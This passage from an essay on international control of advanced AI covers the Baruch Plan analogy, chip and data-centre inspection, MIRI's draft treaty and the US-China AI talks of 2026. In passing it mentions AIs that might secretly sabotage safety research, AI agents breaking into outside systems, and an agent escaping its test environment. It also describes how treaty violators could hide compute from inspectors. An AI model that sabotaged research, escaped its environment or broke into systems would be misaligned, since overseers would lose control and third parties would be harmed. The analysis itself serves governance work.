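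Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in ten years. He thinks they probably could with the help of a billion honest AIs that think 100 times as fast as people. Under *A Narrow Path*, researchers would go without that help for at least ten years, but they would also avoid having to trust AIs that might secretly sabotage the research. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted Plan A.

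*AI 2040* also includes Plan S, a much longer halt. In the discussion with the commenter who wanted research restricted, one author called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant preferred to sharply limit the supply of chips while letting research on algorithms continue, and guessed that this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Nobody has worked out these alternatives in as much detail as Plan A. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) asks for competing scenarios because writing a plan out year by year can expose problems that are easy to miss in a summary.

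## Could rival governments agree, and check that the agreement is kept?

A ban, a joint programme and a slowdown all require rival governments to accept limits and detect violations. Governments first tried and failed to do this for a comparably dangerous technology in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how the world could control atomic energy. The committee's technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their conclusions, published in March, became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

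The advisers proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. They didn't want to rely on inspectors alone, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have had to guess what its owner intended. Under the proposal, any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its owner said it was for. Countries could still do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and still have plants on theirs.

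Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, made it stricter. He wanted punishment for violators to be guaranteed and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and every permanent member would keep its veto.

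At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Either Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, or Truman would have had to give up the bomb before he knew what Stalin was hiding. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, so he might well have refused any version of the plan. Baruch's position on the veto made it easier for Stalin to refuse but probably wasn't the reason he did.

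### What carries over to AI

The advisers' best idea was that it is easier to check whether a forbidden facility exists than to judge what a permitted one is for, and this applies well to AI. Under MAGIC, for example, inspectors who found a huge training cluster outside the consortium would not have to work out what its owner was planning.

Both technologies also depend on something scarce. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier AI needs specialised chips. Chips may be easier to track at the start, because so few factories can make the best ones.

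In other respects, AI would be harder to control than atomic energy. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, whereas a kilogram of uranium makes no bigger explosion this year than last year. Model weights, unlike uranium, can be stolen over the internet. Enrichment plants leave chemical traces, but an AI data centre looks much like any other. Atomic energy also had almost no commercial value in 1946, while AI companies are now among the most valuable in the world, and their owners would lobby against any treaty that closed them.

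Governments in 1946 had also seen what happened to Hiroshima. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and officials who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to make sacrifices to prevent it.

The dispute over who goes first would probably return. The United States would want to count China's chips before giving up its lead, and China would want an end to American export controls before allowing the count. But the gap between the rivals is smaller than in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union had nothing to trade. The United States and China both have advanced AI, and each has something to gain from slowing the other down.

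### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would start by counting chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few other companies supply the memory and the chipmaking machines. Inspectors at these factories could record every new chip and its buyer. This needs no new technology, but it needs China's cooperation, because Chinese factories now make AI chips too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply chain, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China succeeds, records kept in Taiwan will cover a smaller share of its chips.

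Chips already in use are harder to count. Scher and colleagues argue, contrary to some others, that these chips will still matter once new ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. If the world had an illustrative 20 million H100 equivalents (the H100 was Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023) and inspectors missed 1.5% of them, as in Plan A, 300,000 would remain hidden. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in just over three months.

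Owners would then declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit to verify the declarations. They could check serial numbers, read power meters, install cameras and seal equipment, much as nuclear inspectors do. Governments could begin this as soon as they agreed to it. The main objection is that inspectors might steal secrets, which would be especially serious if the inspectors came from a rival country.

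Checking what the chips are computing is much harder. A company that says its chips only run an approved model could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights and keep a log of every job. The inspectors would rerun a random sample of the jobs on a computer they trust and compare the results. If 1% of the logged jobs were part of a secret training run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.95.

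This works only if the company can't leave jobs out of the log. The same job can also give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors would have to accept small discrepancies, and a company could try to hide violations within them. Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder because a model trained this way spends much of its training producing answers, which looks like ordinary use.

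Chips that recorded their own activity and resisted tampering would help inspectors check compliance. Some chips can already produce a signed statement about the software they are running, but Scher and colleagues say such remote checks are at an early stage. An owner whose chips inspectors had never found could also refuse to install the update needed for these checks. Inspectors would therefore need regular physical access at first. Inference-only chips, proposed in October 2026, would avoid much of this work for new chips because inspectors could check the design at the factory, but existing chips could still train models.

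Finally, someone has to look for undeclared sites. Nuclear inspectors learned this after the 1991 Gulf War, when they discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been visiting declared sites for years. Large data centres are visible to satellites and use a lot of electricity. The table shows what a secret project would need to finish a training run in one year, assuming it runs H100s at 40% of their theoretical speed and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

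| Size of the training run | H100s needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 110 megawatts |

A 110-megawatt site is hard to hide, but a 0.1-megawatt site could fit in an office building, and no satellite would pick it out. A low compute limit gives a larger margin of safety but is harder to police from outside, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records, spies and whistleblowers. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which makes small sites even harder to find.

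The next table separates what governments could do now from what still needs work.

| Task | Possible now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Factory and sales records | Chip identities that nobody can fake |
| Find old chips | Declarations, customs records, intelligence | Location checks that owners can't evade |
| Inspect data centres | Visits, cameras, power meters | Checks that don't expose secrets |
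| Check what chips compute | Inspectors with access to the machines and code | Tamper-resistant chips and complete logs |
| Detect hidden sites | Satellites, electricity data, whistleblowers | A reliable way to find small sites |

Most of the methods in the middle column depend on access, so governments could begin before the technology is finished. But the most intrusive inspections would then come first, when the parties trust each other least.

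### A treaty in full

Scher and colleagues, at MIRI, published the most complete draft of a treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from moving towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft sets several limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
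| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

Without the limit on further training, a company could keep improving a model it trained before the treaty.

The limit on chips applies the lesson of 1946, because inspectors who found 100 H100s in an undeclared warehouse wouldn't need to know what they were for. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks, so inspectors could not be sure of catching everyone who skipped the approval process.

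A cheater could also connect several small clusters. Ten working together would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. The draft counts chips that share a job as one cluster even if they are in different buildings, but inspectors would first have to notice the connection.

Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing. They could look at the material but not take it away. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method might come from forbidden research. Officials could stop a run that produced worrying abilities.

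These rules would give the United States and China great power over other countries' science. A university in Brazil would need permission from both countries to train a fairly modest model. The draft reduces this power by exempting work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, which could exceed the 10²⁴ limit under supervision.

Unlike Baruch, Scher and colleagues would allow vetoes. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either could overrule the treaty's technical staff. That makes the treaty easier for both to sign but weaker once they disagree. If someone discovered a training method that made the 10²⁴ limit too generous, the head of the technical staff could lower the limit at once, but only for thirty days, after which either country could restore the old one. The council would also approve surprise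 inspections, and if this requires consensus too, each country could block inspections on its own territory.

Each of the two countries would continue its own spying and satellite surveillance, so neither would depend entirely on the council. This arrangement follows the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side checked the other. It also suits countries that would never trust an international agency with the final decision.

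### Research, enforcement and cost

Limits on computing would weaken as algorithms improved, so the draft also bans some research. Officials would interview the relatively few people able to do this research, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. None of these methods is very reliable against a government that wants to cheat, because research can be done anywhere and is harder to locate than chips. Turning secret research into a dangerous system would still require chips, so the research ban is probably most useful for keeping the chip limits effective for longer.

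The draft treaty would also put pressure on countries that didn't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If a non-member pursued superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. Disruption carries the same risk as deterrence by sabotage, since the country outside the treaty might have nuclear weapons. But the coalition could cite a written rule, and two superpowers acting together would be harder to defy than one.

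Taiwan is a special case because of its chip factories and its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that it isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles. Taiwan accepts inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and could do something similar for AI.

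Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has major drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and the AI industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues think the danger of tyranny would be greater without a treaty, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That argument persuades only people who expect superintelligence soon, since anyone else would think the treaty expands surveillance to prevent an imaginary danger.

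The draft also leaves the world's chips intact, so a country that abandoned the treaty could start training quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors to give enough warning.

The draft treaty lets people continue to run existing models, and it aims to stop development before any of them can do much to automate AI research. That choice has become harder to defend in 2026, because Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research. A treaty that started now would probably have to cover how companies use the models they already have. Scher and colleagues accept that this would make inspections more intrusive.

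### An inspectorate first, or a convention later?

Some advocates of international control think a joint laboratory is the wrong place to start, because the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement, which more research wouldn't supply. They want governments to agree now on a few red lines, such as no AI that can copy itself without permission, and then create an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. A new agency is also much easier to set up than a merger of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders compete with each other and whose shareholders would have to agree or be overruled.

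Governments have agreed on a principle before settling the details. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed countries to protect the ozone layer without specifying how. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with limits on specific chemicals, which governments then tightened several times. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

But the nuclear record is only partly encouraging. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Four extra nuclear powers in over fifty years is fewer than many people feared. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, an AGI agreement would have to prevent every such failure.

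Oppenheimer and his colleagues also thought that talented scientists would rather build things than police them, and that an inspection agency that did no research of its own would soon fall behind the people it was supposed to watch. AI inspection would have the same problems, and recruiting would be even harder because AI companies pay far more. A joint laboratory could train experts who understand frontier models from working on them.

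Governments could create both an inspectorate and an exclusive laboratory, and the order matters more than the choice between them. An inspectorate would be useful under a ban, a slowdown or a monopoly, and an exclusive laboratory needs one from its first day because otherwise nobody could tell whether it was really exclusive. Scher and colleagues also leave room for a laboratory later, since they include a cautious, globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting their proposed ban.

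MacAskill also suggests that governments that aren't ready to accept any limits could agree now to hold an international convention once an intelligence explosion began, and negotiate then about how to govern it. They would give up nothing today. Sceptics could sign too, because there would be no convention if the explosion never came. Leaders would also know more about the danger by the time they met.

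Governments would struggle to agree on when the intelligence explosion had begun. METR's estimate of the current speed-up at Anthropic is very uncertain, so a government that was behind could cite the top of the range as proof that it had, while one that was ahead could cite the bottom and carry on. They could avoid some of this argument by agreeing in advance on what to measure and who would measure it.

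Time would also be very short. The United States presented the Baruch Plan ten months after Hiroshima, and diplomats took another six months to reach an inconclusive vote. During an intelligence explosion, AI could advance as much in six months of talks as it previously did in years. A convention would therefore need a pause in AI development while it met, and inspectors would have to be ready beforehand to check that pause. A convention makes more sense as a supplement to early work on verification than as a replacement for it.

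### What governments have agreed so far

Public appeals have gone much further than governments. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. A statement the following month called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe. Its signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

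Scientists from rival countries have agreed more easily than their governments. In March 2024 a group that included Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and endorsed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power or helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Their statement shows that people in rival countries can describe the same dangers, but none of the scientists could commit a government to anything.

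In September 2026 Altman and Amodei took their concerns to the UN Security Council. Six days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. But it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not cover any Chinese company. It could still be useful if it gives auditors experience in checking frontier developers, which a treaty could later draw on.

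In their own agreement that month, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for all AI, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

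The incident channel addresses a real danger, that one government could mistake a break-in by AI agents for a deliberate attack by the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how either government would convince the other that it wasn't, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into both Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal.

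But a channel needs rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would exclude an agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage, although such an escape might be the best early warning of loss of control.

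Chinese commentary suggests a similar agenda. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, calls on the two sides in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* to define a major risk and to settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to report. In an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent also wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), but he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

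Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Their wording is more ambitious than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

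It is also less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Satellite images can't show whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply pressed a button. The agreement is a sign that both leaders want to be seen to take the danger seriously, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept inspections.

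The formal dialogue was due to hold its second session on 27 November, according to Taiwan's *United Daily News*. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first in September. It isn't yet clear whether the second took place.

A larger deal faces several obstacles. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out anything like an Atomic Development Authority while he is president. Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A dispute over chips is particularly bad for verification, because a country that has to smuggle or secretly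 rent chips has a strong reason not to let anyone count them.

Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. He notes that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place.

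Political opinion could change faster than these forecasts imply. After the midterm elections, in which the Republicans lost ground, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that it was hard to see how people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Neither speaks for the government, but in 2024 either view would have been surprising from someone in their position.

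Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Triolo suggests that each government require its own companies to report incidents, and that the two governments then agree on which ones to share. This is probably the most useful thing the two leaders could do in Miami, and neither country would lose its place in the race by doing it. Each government could also partly check that the other was keeping its promise, because the victims of a break-in often notice it. If Chinese engineers traced an attack to an American laboratory and the American government had not reported it, the Chinese government would know that the reporting channel had failed.
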